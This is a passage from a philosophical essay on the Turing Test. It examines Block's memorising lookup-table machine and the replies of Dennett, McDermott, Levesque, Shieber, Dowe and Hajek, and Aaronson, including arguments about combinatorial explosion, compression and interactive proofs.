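Smoke is good evidence of fire even though one can conceive of smoke without fire. Likewise, doing well in the game could be good evidence of thinking even if one can conceive of a machine that does well without thinking. But Copeland and Proudfoot can't ignore other possible worlds altogether. If no machine ever does well in the game, "every machine that does well thinks" is trivially true in the actual world, because there are no such machines. A useful test requires the stronger claim that any machine we could build under the actual laws of nature would think if it did well. Turing himself asked about "imaginable"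 computers, meaning to include ones that nobody had yet built.

The stronger claim is harder to support, because ruling out the lookup table doesn't rule out other shortcuts. Copeland and Proudfoot's reply therefore answers Block's example well but is only part of a case for the test.

### Dennett's searching questions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to add to that case in a 1985 essay, reprinted as Dennett (2004), *Can Machines Think?* He argued that the test is more than strong enough if the judge can ask about anything and uses that freedom well. He thought that anything able to win the game as Turing described it could also do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things.

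One of his examples comes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. A judge types, "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence", and asks who "they" are. The answer is the group, but it becomes the committee if she changes "advocated" to "feared". The two sentences have the same grammar, so answering correctly requires knowing something about parades and permits, what officials worry about, and why a group that favours violence might want to march. The judge can make up such a question in seconds, on any subject, and the programmer can't tell in advance what knowledge it will require.

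A few questions can therefore test a great deal of knowledge. Suppose a program can handle nine out of ten questions of this kind, and the judge picks questions at random. The program has about a 35 per cent chance of answering ten questions without a mistake, but only about half a per cent chance of answering fifty without a mistake. An examiner relies on the same principle when she sets six questions on a year's work.

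Dennett compares the Turing Test with a quick test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch a professional match and eat quenelles de brochet à la Nantua for lunch. Although these things are not what makes a city great, a city that offers all four almost certainly has much else to offer, and nobody would go to the trouble of providing only those four in order to pass.

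The Loebner competition supports Dennett's warning about weakened versions of the test. According to McDermott, interviews usually lasted five minutes, the judges knew little about AI, and the organisers asked them not to probe too sharply. Contestants adapted by inventing zany characters, asking the judges about themselves, and printing long prepared speeches to use up the time. A judge with an hour and a supply of questions like Winograd's would have exposed these programs easily. Even so, Dennett wrote in his foreword to Epstein (2008), *Parsing the Turing Test*, that the contests had brought important and unexpected observations to light.

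Turing's rules may not allow such questions. Proudfoot (2024), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, holds that his test is "qualitative and discursive" and disallows tricky questions of this type. Her example is the question of who was defenceless in a sentence saying that John Wilkes Booth shot Abraham Lincoln "because he was defenseless". But a judge who may discuss sonnets and winter's days can surely ask what a pronoun refers to.

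The memorising machine is a more serious problem, because its table covers both versions of the parade question and every variant the questioner might invent. Searching questions work by exposing gaps in a program's knowledge, and this machine by definition has no gaps. Dennett therefore has to rule it out on other grounds, by amending Block's definition to exclude combinatorial explosion.

Searching questions also do not show whose knowledge the judge is testing. The teletype that connects her to a human player would pass every one of them, because it relays the human's answers. If she asks good questions and keeps getting good answers, she can reasonably conclude that something intelligent is responsible for the answers, but she needs a further reason to conclude that it is the device in front of her.

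### Whether the machine only recites

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami attributes the lack of intelligence of the machine in Block's example to its linguistic behaviour. He argues that the example supports some version of behaviourism, contrary to Block's own reading of it. He cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

Block designed the machine to reply as sensibly as a person would, so it is not obvious what the behavioural fault could be. One natural suggestion is that the machine recites lines somebody gave it in advance and doesn't converse at all. Reciting and telling are different acts, even when the words are the same. An actor who says "I am dying" on stage has not told anyone that he is dying, and we don't need to study his brain to know this.

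We normally find out whether someone is reciting by interrupting them. If a member of the audience calls for a doctor during a play, an actor will either ignore her or drop the script, and either response shows that he was reciting. Interrupting the machine doesn't expose it in this way, because it has a scripted reply to every interruption. If "behaviour" means what the system types and would type, nothing in its behaviour during an hour's test shows that it is reciting.

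The difference must then lie in something else, which Block's accidental machine, the table that came into existence by chance, helps to identify. Nobody wrote its replies, so if reciting means repeating words that someone else composed, the machine doesn't recite. A critic who objects only to reciting then has no reason to call it unintelligent, even though it types the same replies as the machine the programmers built. Whether a machine has this fault therefore depends on where its replies came from, which is an origin condition.

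A critic might say instead that the accidental machine recites too, because all its replies were stored before the conversation began, regardless of their source. But saying that a machine stores its replies in full and doesn't compose them describes how it produces them, so Block could accept this claim as a version of psychologism.

The proposal remains behaviourist only if we widen the notion of behaviour. Promising, for instance, is something people do, but whether someone has promised depends on what went before and on how the words fit into her life. A machine that types "I only take tea with lemon" has never drunk tea and will never refuse a cup, so its behaviour outside the conversation really does differ from a person's. Block's answer is the robot whose table covers its movements as well as its words, and which would therefore refuse the cup. Block can remove every behavioural difference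 by adding to the table, except that any finite table eventually runs out.

So the diagnosis of recitation is at best partly behavioural. It could still be a correct account of intelligence, which would count against psychologism. But it would not help a judge in a Turing Test, who sees the typed words and not their history.

### Turning a model of a mind into a table

McDermott challenges the step in Block's argument that almost everyone accepts, namely that the machine is not intelligent. He calls the machine the Humongous-Table Program. He argues from three ground rules that a table could be a mind in an unusual form, so nobody can dismiss it just because it is a table. He is not trying to rescue the Turing Test, which he thinks has mostly had a bad influence on AI research.

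1. **The table must be exhaustive.** A programmer may not shrink it with tricks. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that", and later asks for her name. A true table needs a separate branch for every name she could have given. It is tempting to use one branch and a memory slot that holds the name, but each such device brings the program closer to ordinary AI, and nobody has made a realistic proposal for shrinking the table much without solving the hard problems of that field. By McDermott's rough estimate, a judge limited to 500 characters, mostly in common words, could open the conversation in about 10^367 ways. The observable universe contains only about 10^185 of the smallest volumes that physicists use.
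2. **No team of sentient beings may create the table by acting out the conversations.** Otherwise it would only transmit their thoughts.
3. **A computational model of a human mind must remain a possibility.** It may leave out conscious experience, but it has to account for the rest. McDermott points out that much of cognitive science works on this assumption. If it is false, no computer could pass the test by having a mind, and Block's argument is unnecessary.

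The rule against actors disqualifies the table as Block described it, so McDermott argues for the rule at length. He starts with an actor who takes the test herself, over a wire, pretending to be Aunt Bertha. This is plainly cheating. In the next case, each member of a vast troupe records Aunt Bertha's answer to one possible remark before the judge types anything. The judge hears the recording that fits, and the troupe then prepares for the judge's next remark. This is still cheating, with a short delay. The troupe could also work two remarks ahead, then three, and finally record the whole conversation tree before the test begins. McDermott sees no point in the series at which the judge stops talking to the actors, however long the delay.

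Block can identify such a point. While the troupe is only a few remarks ahead, its members have to learn what the judge typed before they can go on. Once they have recorded the entire tree, they no longer need to learn anything from her. Block used this difference to distinguish his machine from a two-way radio. It shows that the finished table has a capacity of its own, but not that it has any thoughts of its own. If having thoughts is what matters, McDermott's rule still holds.

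He therefore needs a table that no actors made, and he gets one from a compiler. A compiler is a program that translates other programs into a form that a computer can run, often rewriting them to run faster. For instance, if a program has to repeat an instruction and checks before each repetition whether to continue, a compiler may write the instruction out three times in a row and so save most of the checks. The program gets longer, but it does the same job. McDermott applies rewriting of this kind to a computational model of Aunt Bertha, which under his third rule might exist and be as intelligent as she is. In outline, the procedure is as follows:

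1. Begin with the model. It reads a remark, works out a reply using a store of beliefs called the knowledge base, prints the reply, brings the knowledge base up to date, and starts again.
2. Add a record of the most time that could be left. After each exchange, subtract the shortest time in which the judge could have typed her remark and the time that the reply took. The cycle can then repeat only a finite number of times in the hour.
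3. Replace the general instruction for handling a remark with a separate branch for each remark that the judge could make.
4. In each branch, the remark and the contents of the knowledge base are now fixed. Work out the reply in advance, making any random choices now, and replace all the code that produced it with an instruction to print it. Work out the new knowledge base too.
5. Each branch ends by starting the cycle again. Write the cycle out in full at that point and treat the next remark in the same way. Continue until no branch has any time left.
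6. Flatten the branches into one long list of entries of the form "if the first remark was A and the second was C, print D".

Once a branch is complete, nothing in it consults the knowledge base any longer, and McDermott discards it. The result is the memorising machine.

A small invented program illustrates the procedure. The judge has two turns, and on each she can type only "I'm Ann", "I'm Bob" or "What's my name?" The program has one memory slot. If she gives a name, the program stores it there and prints "Hello". If she asks for her name, it prints whatever is in the slot, or "You haven't told me" if the slot is empty. The procedure turns this program into a list of twelve entries, three for the first turn and nine for the second. One entry has the program print "Ann" if the judge typed "I'm Ann" and then "What's my name?", and another has it print "Bob" if she typed "I'm Bob" and then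 the same question. The new program gives the judge the same replies as the original but has no memory slot.

McDermott then asks at which step the intelligent program stops being intelligent. Its abilities never change. If Aunt Bertha has a doctorate in mathematics, every version from the original model to the table can discuss mathematics. The rewriting is mechanical. He concludes that if the model has mental states, the table has them too.

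McDermott expects readers to object that the table only looks things up. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, in a textbook on the philosophy of mind, compare it with someone who can find square roots only by consulting a printed list and so doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott thinks this confuses the machine with an imaginary clerk inside it. On his view, the candidate for intelligence is the whole system, which can be in a state of remembering that the judge set it three arithmetic problems. It is in that state whenever the conversation so far includes the problems and its later replies would reflect them. It is never in a state of remembering a lookup, just as people don't remember sending signals from one part of the brain to another.

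This definition of remembering is openly behaviourist, so it must answer Chisholm and Geach's objection. McDermott replies that if a believer had only an hour to live and could do nothing but type, one could list everything she would do without mentioning her other mental states. Every statement about what she believes would then be equivalent to an enormous but finite statement about what she would type.

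The argument's central weakness is that an optimised program need not keep the mental properties of the original. McDermott's steps preserve what the program types, but whether they also preserve its thoughts is the question he set out to answer. Only someone who already believes that thoughts depend on behaviour alone can assume that the steps preserve them. Even if no single step seems to remove the program's thoughts, it doesn't follow that they survive all the steps, because small changes can add up to a large one, as when day gradually turns into night.

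A compiler can also change the procedure a program uses, which is what psychologism is about. For example, it could take the program that calculates the day of the week from the rules of the calendar, run it on all 73,000 dates, save the answers, and delete the calculation, turning it into the program with the list. The new program would give the same answers for those dates but would no longer calculate them. If intelligence requires a particular kind of procedure, this sort of optimisation can remove the intelligence.

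The fourth step of the procedure raises another problem. To find out what the model would say to each remark, the compiler must carry out the model's reasoning or something equivalent to it. If running the model amounts to thinking, as McDermott's third rule allows, a great deal of thinking may go on while the compiler works, and the table records the results. McDermott ruled out a table that actors had made because it would only play back what they had thought, and the same objection seems to apply to a table that plays back what the model thought.

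McDermott could answer that the actors are other people, whereas the model and the table are one program at two stages of its history, so nobody else's thoughts are involved. This fairly answers the charge of relaying, but it doesn't show that any thinking takes place during the test, when the machine looks up the judge's remarks in the table and prints what it finds.

McDermott's argument succeeds against one of Block's reasons for dismissing the machine, that all the intelligence it shows is that of its programmers, because McDermott has described a table whose replies no programmer thought of. The argument does not affect Block's view that lookup is too simple a process to count as intelligent, since Block applied that view to the accidental table as well.

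## The condition against combinatorial explosion

Dennett wanted to keep the capacity definition of intelligence without counting the memorising machine as intelligent. At a 1978 conference in Cincinnati, he responded to an early version of Block's paper by objecting that the machine does not refute the view AI researchers actually hold. He argued that they would add a clause to the definition, so that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any stimuli "in a way that averts exponential explosion of search".

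The clause draws on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, who thought that preventing what they called the "exponential explosion of search" requires intelligence. Computers solve many problems by searching through possibilities, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially as the search looks further ahead. In a game with thirty legal moves at each turn, a program that examines every line of play has 900 to consider if it looks two moves ahead and 810,000 if it looks four ahead. A good player sees at once that most moves are not worth considering. A machine that succeeds only because it has room for every possibility has avoided the task that, on this view, requires intelligence.

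### How large the table would be

Block roughly estimates how many conversations his machine would have to store. The psychologist George Miller had calculated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of these make sense. An hour's test might contain 100 such sentences, counting both sides of the conversation, which gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible strings. Physicists usually put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10^80.

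The tree-searching version needs far less storage. It stores only one reply to each of the judge's remarks, so the tree branches only when the judge speaks. If the judge has fifty turns, it needs about (10^15)^50, or 10^750, replies. But the tree still grows by a factor of 10^15 with each exchange.

These figures are too high in one way and too low in another. The 10^1500 strings include many in which the machine's half makes no sense, and the programmers would discard those. But the judge may type whatever she likes, so 10^15 possibilities per turn is much too low. If she could type any of Miller's grammatical sentences, even the tree would need 10^1500 replies. McDermott estimates that there are 10^367 possible opening remarks, which is more than Miller's count of sentences.

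Block hoped that tricks such as restricting the judge to Basic English might make the table small enough for a human conversation. McDermott counts 10^185 smallest possible volumes in the observable universe. Even if each could hold a whole reply, a table for fifty turns would fit only if the judge had no more than about 5,000 possible remarks on each turn. The 850 words of Basic English already make 722,500 two-word strings, so a smaller vocabulary is not enough. The programmers would need methods that do more than look up a reply for each possible conversation.

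### Levesque's two books for addition

Because it is hard to say what a small program for conversation would contain, the computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), compares a table with a short program for a much simpler task. He was replying to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself in a room with a book of instructions for answering messages in Chinese. Searle's replies convince Chinese speakers outside, yet he understands none of the messages, and he says that memorising the book would not change this. Levesque answers that whether Searle would understand Chinese after memorising the book depends on which book it is.

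In Levesque's version, the person in the room can't add. Each message contains twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person must return their sum. The first book he considers has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on, then copies out the answer. Nobody would call this adding, but the book needs (10^10)^20, or 10^200, entries. Even on Levesque's generous figure of 10^100 atoms in the universe, every atom would have to hold 10^100 numbers. A partial book with 10^20 entries, which he thought was about the limit of what anyone could build at the time, would have a one in 10^180 chance of covering a random list.

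The second book is a pamphlet, and its method is roughly as follows:

1. Use a table with ten rows and ten columns to find the sum of any two digits.
2. Use that table to add a single digit to a three-digit number, carrying where necessary.
3. Repeat this to add up a column of twenty digits, starting from whatever the previous column carried over.
4. Work through the ten columns from right to left, writing down the last digit of each total and carrying the rest.

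A table with a hundred entries and a page or two of instructions now replace 10^200 entries. If the messages contained twenty-one numbers, the first book would have to be ten billion times as long, but the second would need only an instruction to repeat one step once more per column. Levesque says that anyone who learns the pamphlet has learnt to add, even if she has never heard of addition and doesn't know that the symbols are numbers.

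He also considers an intermediate case, in which the person has a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which takes 10^20 entries, and uses it to add the numbers in the list one after another. Levesque counts this as addition, but in base ten billion rather than base ten. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, though, the person could look up the answer in one step, and Levesque would not call that adding. Both cases use the same table, so its size can't explain the difference. Levesque thinks we say that someone can add when her procedure extends easily to longer lists and larger numbers.

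Levesque argues that anything which gives the right sum for all 10^200 lists, without the impossibly large table, must take the numbers apart and combine the results, and that we would call any such procedure addition. He compares it with a method of multiplication that Karatsuba and Ofman published in 1962. For two n-digit numbers, the school method takes about n^2 steps and theirs takes about n^1.58. The two methods work quite differently, but both are multiplication. Levesque concludes that nobody could fake conversation either, since it is far more complex than adding twenty numbers.

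The argument is persuasive about addition because we are willing to call almost any method of working out a sum "adding", though Levesque still has to rule out using a calculator or phoning a friend, either of which would need very little storage in the room. We may not want to apply the word "thinking" as broadly, and Block does not. The example shows that a system without room for the table must do something other than look up whole answers, but it doesn't show that a system that holds a conversation without looking up its replies is thinking.

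### Block's three objections

Block first answers Dennett by saying that the amendment concedes the argument. The new clause concerns how a system produces its replies, so it is a condition on internal processing, "albeit a minimal one", and anyone who accepts it has accepted psychologism. Block is right, because the amended definition could count one system as intelligent and another as not, even if both gave the same replies to everything.

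Shieber reads Block as also claiming that a Turing Test cannot test for the condition because the condition is psychologistic. Block writes that the condition is psychologistic, but not that a conversation can't test for it. That further claim needs a separate argument, because behaviour can be good evidence of what is inside a system. If a program names the right weekday for every date up to the end of 2099 and fails on every later one, the judge has good reason to think that it contains a list ending there. Shieber therefore concedes psychologism but argues that a conversation can show whether a system meets the condition.

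Block's second objection is a dilemma about the word "averts". A system might *postpone* the explosion by using a method whose demands grow exponentially, but only on tasks short enough for its resources. Or it might *avoid* such methods altogether. If postponing is enough, Block says, his machine or some variant of it may qualify, since it may last through a reasonable test. If a system has to avoid explosive methods, people may not qualify, because our minds may use them on small problems.

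People might sometimes use methods that explode combinatorially. Someone deciding which of five friends to invite to dinner, when some of them dislike each other, can run through all 32 possible guest lists. This method explodes, since twenty friends would give more than a million lists, but it works for small dinners, and using it does not make the host unintelligent. If a definition of intelligence required people to avoid all explosive methods, whether we count as intelligent would depend on details of psychology that nobody knows.

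The "postpone" half of the dilemma works only against a definition of intelligence. In a universe where matter is infinitely divisible, a table for an hour's conversation might fit in a small box, and the machine would then satisfy the amended definition, which is enough to refute a claim about the concept of intelligence. In our universe, Block's figures suggest that the machine could not postpone the explosion for anything like an hour, and he does not work out the size of any variant that could. If Dennett's clause only has to separate thinkers from lookup tables in the actual world, he can choose "postpone" without counting the machine as intelligent.

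Finally, Block objects that the amendment is ad hoc. If we add a clause whenever a counterexample turns up, we can never be sure that there won't be another counterexample. He supports this by describing machines that simulate a person without exponential search, which he suspects are also unintelligent.

Shieber replies that the clause is not ad hoc, because it makes precise the idea that an agent must produce its replies without having memorised them. The clause does have an independent motive, and Newell and Simon stressed explosion for reasons unrelated to Block's machine. But a well-motivated clause can still admit new counterexamples. This one excludes only memorising on a scale that grows exponentially with the task, so it allows the small program with the list of weekdays, which has memorised every answer it gives.

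### From search to storage

The amended definition refers to an explosion of search, but the tree-searching machine does not have to search for long. If it keeps the 10^15 entries below each point in alphabetical order, it can find the judge's remark by checking the middle entry, discarding the half of the list that can't contain the remark, and repeating this with what is left. This takes about fifty comparisons for each remark, or 2,500 for the whole hour, ignoring the time that signals would take to cross such an enormous store. Taken literally, a ban on exponential search might therefore not exclude the machine.

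Shieber notices that the machine's size grows exponentially, but its search time does not. He therefore rewrites the clause as a limit on storage. In his version, an agent is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of verbal stimuli "without requiring storage exponential in the length of the sequence". This compactness condition limits the resources an agent can use without specifying an algorithm.

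Shieber also replaces the definition with a one-way conditional. An agent that meets the condition is intelligent, but one that fails it may be intelligent too. If people turned out to use exponential methods, the conditional would still be true, so one half of Block's dilemma no longer refutes it, but it wouldn't apply to them. Block says in another context that a sufficient condition that humans don't satisfy would be of little interest to his opponents. This objection is weaker if Shieber's condition limits only storage, because people may search through many possibilities without storing a reply to each.

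A second difficulty is that the word "exponential" describes growth across a series of machines built for longer and longer conversations, but a judge talks to only one machine, with a fixed amount of storage. In the small example of a conversation tree in which the judge has two possible remarks on each turn, the table grows exponentially, from fourteen replies for three turns to thirty for four and sixty-two for five. But a machine with fourteen stored replies could equally belong to a series that grows by fourteen replies at a time, and nothing about that one machine determines which series it belongs to.

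Growth rates can also mislead about how many steps an algorithm takes on an input of a particular length. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, mentions the objection that an algorithm taking 1.00000001^n steps on an input of length n would be much faster in practice than one taking n^10000 steps, although the first grows exponentially and the second does not. If n is 50, the first takes about one step and the second takes about 10^16990. Theorists accept the risk because such extreme cases seldom arise. Aaronson also doubts whether it makes sense to extend the Turing Test to conversations of any length, since the test compares machines with people, whose capacity for conversation is finite.

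Shieber's second wording avoids the difficulty. He requires the capacity to reply sensibly to a sequence of stimuli whose length is "at least logarithmic in the storage capacity of the agent". If the judge has b possible remarks on each turn, a table for n turns needs about b^n replies, so a store of S replies covers only about log S / log b turns. If b is 10^15, a store of 10^20 replies covers the first turn but not the second, and each further turn takes 10^15 times as much storage. The length of a test and the size of a store are both single numbers, so one can compare them without knowing what family the machine belongs to.

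Shieber considers the two wordings logically equivalent, since the second only turns an upper limit on the agent's size into a lower limit on the length of the test. The second is more useful to a judge because, if she knows the most a machine could store, she can use it to work out how long to keep talking.

If "logarithmic" is read loosely, the memorising machine satisfies the condition meant to exclude it, because a table built for n turns can handle n turns, and n is proportional to the logarithm of the table's size. Computer scientists normally ignore constant factors when they call something logarithmic, so the condition has to specify units and require a test *longer* than the table could cover. When Shieber applies the condition, he measures storage in bits and asks for tests whose length exceeds the logarithm of that storage.

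### Compression

A full table for the small example would need thirty replies, but a machine with room for only fourteen might still handle every four-turn conversation. It might compute its replies, or it might store one reply and use it at several points in the tree. In the second case its programmers have compressed the table, and some researchers think compression is closely connected with intelligence.

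Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, proposed adding a requirement of this kind. To pass, a candidate would have to converse well and also hold its knowledge of the subject in compressed form. They put "non-behavioural" in the title of a version published the next year because an examiner would have to find out how the candidate represents what it knows, as well as how well it converses.

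Compressing data means stating a pattern once and leaving out the instances that follow from it. The list of 73,000 weekdays shrinks to a few calendar rules and a starting day, whereas a list of random digits hardly shrinks. The minimum message length principle, developed by David Dowe and others, applies this idea to choosing between hypotheses. It favours the hypothesis that gives the shortest message, where the message first states the hypothesis and then uses it to encode the data. A hypothesis that captures a real pattern shortens the second part by more than it adds to the first.

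This matters for intelligence because someone who has found the pattern can deal with new cases. The calendar rules, unlike the list, give the right weekday for a date in 2150. In a paper about a computer program that takes IQ tests, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) discuss compression in connection with inductive learning, which means inferring general rules from particular cases. *Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests* traces the idea to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s, which helped lead to new definitions and measures of intelligence in the 1990s.

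Dowe and Hajek's requirement is stricter than Shieber's in one respect. The list of weekdays is small enough to satisfy any reasonable limit on storage, but it fails a demand for compression because a much shorter program gives the same answers. Their requirement is also harder to apply, because no program can find the shortest possible description of every body of data. An examiner may be able to show that a candidate has compressed its knowledge a great deal, but she can't in general show that further compression was impossible, so she needs to decide in advance how much is enough.

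Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests using the compression ratio on a standard collection of texts as an alternative to Turing's game. A program that predicts text well can give the shortest codes to the most likely continuations, so the size of the compressed file measures how good its predictions are. A fair test must also count the size of the program that unpacks the file, because that program could otherwise contain the texts. Counting it removes the advantage of memorising the texts, without anyone having to inspect how the program works.

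Mahoney argues that compressing text as well as possible is harder than winning Turing's game. If the judge has inaccurate expectations of how people talk, a machine can win by matching those expectations more closely than a real person does. A compression program, however, has to predict what people actually write.

### Efficient and merely possible computation

Aaronson uses the lookup table against people who say that no computer could ever pass the test. He assumes that two people would never need to exchange more than 10^20 bits before one concluded that the other was conscious, which he considers a generous limit. Their conversation then has only finitely many possible histories, so a finite table could give a suitable next reply for each. The table would be far too big for the observable universe, but it shows that some program would pass. Anyone who thinks that computers can't pass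 must therefore show that they would need too much time or storage. Computability theory can't rule out a pass, because it deals only with what a program could do with unlimited resources.

The physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that no computer can reproduce human mathematical understanding, replied to a similar point that a computer might give the right outputs by chance, but that the odds against this are enormous. Aaronson objects that Penrose then has to look inside the computer to tell whether it understands, although he had promised a task that people can do and computers can't. Penrose could have conjectured instead that any program able to pass would need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the test. If that were true, no computer in the observable universe could simulate a human brain. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for the conjecture, and adds that even if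 it were true, mathematicians would have little hope of proving it with what they know now. Computer scientists have not even proved that P differs from NP, which would mean that there are problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find.

For this purpose, any program that gives the right replies counts as able to pass, including the table. Aaronson then asks whether an *efficient* program could pass, meaning one whose running time, memory and length are modest enough that a physical system with about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses could plausibly run it. This limit applies to a single program, so it does not raise the problem about families of machines.

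It is a separate question whether an efficient program that passed would also have a mind. Many of Searle's critics say that it would. They agree that a giant table would understand nothing, but point out that no such table could exist. They say we could explain how a compact program converses so well only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this argument "extremely interesting" but declines to endorse it. The argument suggests that of two programs that give exactly the same replies, one could be sentient and the other not, and that the first would be sentient *because* its use of resources grew only polynomially.

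His caution is reasonable, but the critics don't need such a strong claim. They can say that a program understands because it represents concepts and reasons with them, and that its small size is only evidence that it does. A resource condition then supports a conclusion about the program's procedure, and how strongly depends on whether a small program could converse well in some other way.

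## Shieber's argument that a conversation can reveal memorising

A judge in a Turing Test can't measure a machine's storage, because she sees only what it types. Shieber argues that she can still find out whether it meets the compactness condition if she accepts a tiny chance of error and a weak assumption about physics. He first infers from a sample of conversations that the machine has a general capacity to reply sensibly, even in conversations that nobody has tried. He then argues that a memorising machine with this capacity would need more storage than the universe has room for. He models this reasoning on a method from theoretical computer science, in which a series of random questions can settle some claims that would take far too long to check directly.

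### Interactive proofs

In an ordinary mathematical proof, one person writes down the whole argument and another checks it. In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof, in which a prover exchanges messages with a verifier to convince her that a claim is true. The verifier asks random questions that the prover can answer reliably only if the claim is true. She still has a small chance of being wrong, but she can calculate that chance and reduce it by asking more questions.

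Shieber illustrates the idea with a variation on a protocol that Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson published in 1991. The protocol concerns graphs, sets of points, called nodes, with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same network with different labels. More exactly, their nodes must pair off so that a line connects two nodes in one graph exactly when a line connects their partners in the other.

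For example, six nodes can form a single ring or two separate triangles. Every node has two lines in both graphs, but they are not isomorphic, because only in the ring can one get from any node to any other. This is easy to see with six nodes, but nobody knows an efficient method that always works with thousands, so a verifier with limited computing power may be unable to check for herself whether two graphs are isomorphic.

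Suppose the prover claims that two large graphs, G0 and G1, are not isomorphic. Each round of the protocol goes as follows:

1. The verifier tosses a coin to choose G0 or G1 and keeps the result secret.
2. She copies the chosen graph, shuffles the labels of its nodes at random, and sends the copy to the prover.
3. The prover works out whether the copy is isomorphic to G0. If it is, he replies "0", and otherwise he replies "1".
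4. The verifier accepts the round if his reply matches her coin toss. If it doesn't, she rejects the claim.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the copy matches only one of them, and a capable prover gets every round right. If they are isomorphic, the copy matches both and gives him no clue about the coin, so he can only guess, with a one in two chance of being right. His chance of guessing correctly k times in a row is 1 in 2^k, which is about one in a thousand for ten rounds and one in a billion for thirty.

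The prover's job is much harder, since he must match large graphs while the verifier only shuffles labels and compares a single digit. The judge in a Turing Test is like the verifier, because she can recognise a sensible reply even if she has no idea how to build a machine that converses.

The coin toss must stay secret, because a prover who learnt the results in advance could give the right answers without knowing anything about the graphs. The verifier and the prover could also agree on a list of coin tosses beforehand and produce a perfect record of a proof that never took place. A record of the proof therefore convinces only the verifier, who knows that she tossed the coin fairly and told no one.

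Shieber points out that Turing Tests have the same property. A judge who keeps to a topic she knows the programmers have prepared will produce an impressive transcript from which the reader can learn nothing about the machine's general ability. He calls this a "cooked demo" and says such demos have made many language-processing researchers wary of published transcripts. A referee objected that readers of scientific papers have to trust the experimenter too. Shieber agreed, and answered that this trust rests partly on experience, because incorrect results fail to replicate and faked ones are occasionally discovered.

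Shieber offers interactive proofs as "the right metaphor or analogy" for what a Turing Test provides, but he doesn't claim that the test satisfies their mathematical definition. Phillip Bradford and Michael Wollowski attempted a mathematical treatment in 1994, with the judge as the prover and the two players as verifiers, but Shieber thinks their assumptions are so strong that it is unclear what follows. His own argument includes some exact mathematics about sampling.

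### From a sample to a capacity

A machine's conversational ability is a matter of degree, so the judge needs to estimate it. Shieber compares this to estimating how much of a black dartboard is red by throwing darts at it at random. If three out of four darts land in the red, one might guess that red covers about three quarters of the board. But even if only half the board were red, at least three of the four would land there about 31 per cent of the time. If 75 out of 100 darts land in the red, luck is a much worse explanation, because at least 75 would land there on a half-red board only about once in 3.6 million attempts.

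The Turing Test can be compared to throwing darts at a board to find out how much of it is red. The board is the set of all sequences of remarks that a judge could make, and the red region is the set of sequences to which the machine would reply sensibly. Each dart is a complete test. The judge wants to know the size of the red region, but she learns only where her darts landed, and she will never hit most of the region.

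For the sake of argument, Shieber attributes a general capacity to any machine that would reply sensibly to more than half of all possible sequences. He doesn't require all of them because people also say things that a judge would not consider sensible. The judge gives k tests and passes the machine if it does well on more than 75 per cent of them. A false positive occurs when a machine passes but would reply sensibly to less than half of the sequences.

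To find the chance of a false positive, it is easiest to count failures. A machine exactly on the 50 per cent threshold fails k/2 tests on average. To score more than 75 per cent, it has to fail fewer than k/4, which is less than half its average. A standard result, the Chernoff bound, limits how often this can happen. If the average number of failures in independent tests is µ, the chance that the actual number falls short of µ by a fraction δ or more is at most e^(−µδ²/2). Here µ is k/2 and δ is 1/2, so the chance is at most

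e^(−(k/2)(1/2)²/2) = e^(−k/16).

A machine below the threshold fails more often, so its chance of passing is smaller still.

| Number of tests, k | Upper limit on the chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0019, or about 1 in 520 |
| 300 | 7.2 × 10^-9, or about 1 in 140 million |
| 1,000 | 7.2 × 10^-28, or about 1 in 10^27 |

Shieber gives the same values for 100 and 1,000 tests, but for 300 tests his revised text of February 2008 gives 1 in 10^10, which is about seventy times too small. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber 2006), a summary for AI researchers, gives the same figure. The formula reaches 1 in 10^10 only at about 370 tests. Shieber adds that at this rate one would expect no false positives in a population the size of humanity. With the correct value for 300 tests, the formula would allow nearly sixty false positives among eight billion incapable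 machines.

The slip does not weaken the argument, because the Chernoff bound greatly overstates the risk. The exact chance that a machine on the threshold would do well in at least 225 of 300 tests is less than one in 10^18. For 100 tests, the exact chance is one in 3.6 million, as in the dartboard example, while the bound gives one in 520.

The test must also avoid failing machines that have the capacity. A machine that can handle 90 per cent of all sequences would score below 75 per cent on 100 tests only about four times in a million. This chance also shrinks exponentially as the judge adds tests.

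The choice of 50 and 75 per cent is arbitrary. If the threshold for a capacity is t_l and the pass mark is t_s, the chance of a false positive after k tests is at most e^(−ck), where c = (t_l − t_s)²/(2(1 − t_l)). Shieber says that other thresholds only change the constant c, as long as intelligent people do better than the threshold. This is true, but the constant can greatly change the number of tests the judge needs. Suppose she sets the threshold at 80 per cent, can rely on intelligent people to pass only 85 per cent of the tests, and puts the pass mark halfway between. Then c falls from 1/16 to 1/640, and she needs 4,000 tests instead of 100 for the same assurance. At a minute each, they would take about 67 hours instead of less than two.

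These figures assume that the judge draws each sequence independently and at random from all the possible ones, which is hard for a human judge to do. They also limit only the chance that a machine without the capacity would pass, not the chance that a machine that has passed lacks the capacity. Suppose a laboratory gives 100 tests each to a million incapable machines and one capable one. The formula allows up to 1,900 of the incapable machines to pass. If that many did, nearly all the machines that passed would lack the capacity.

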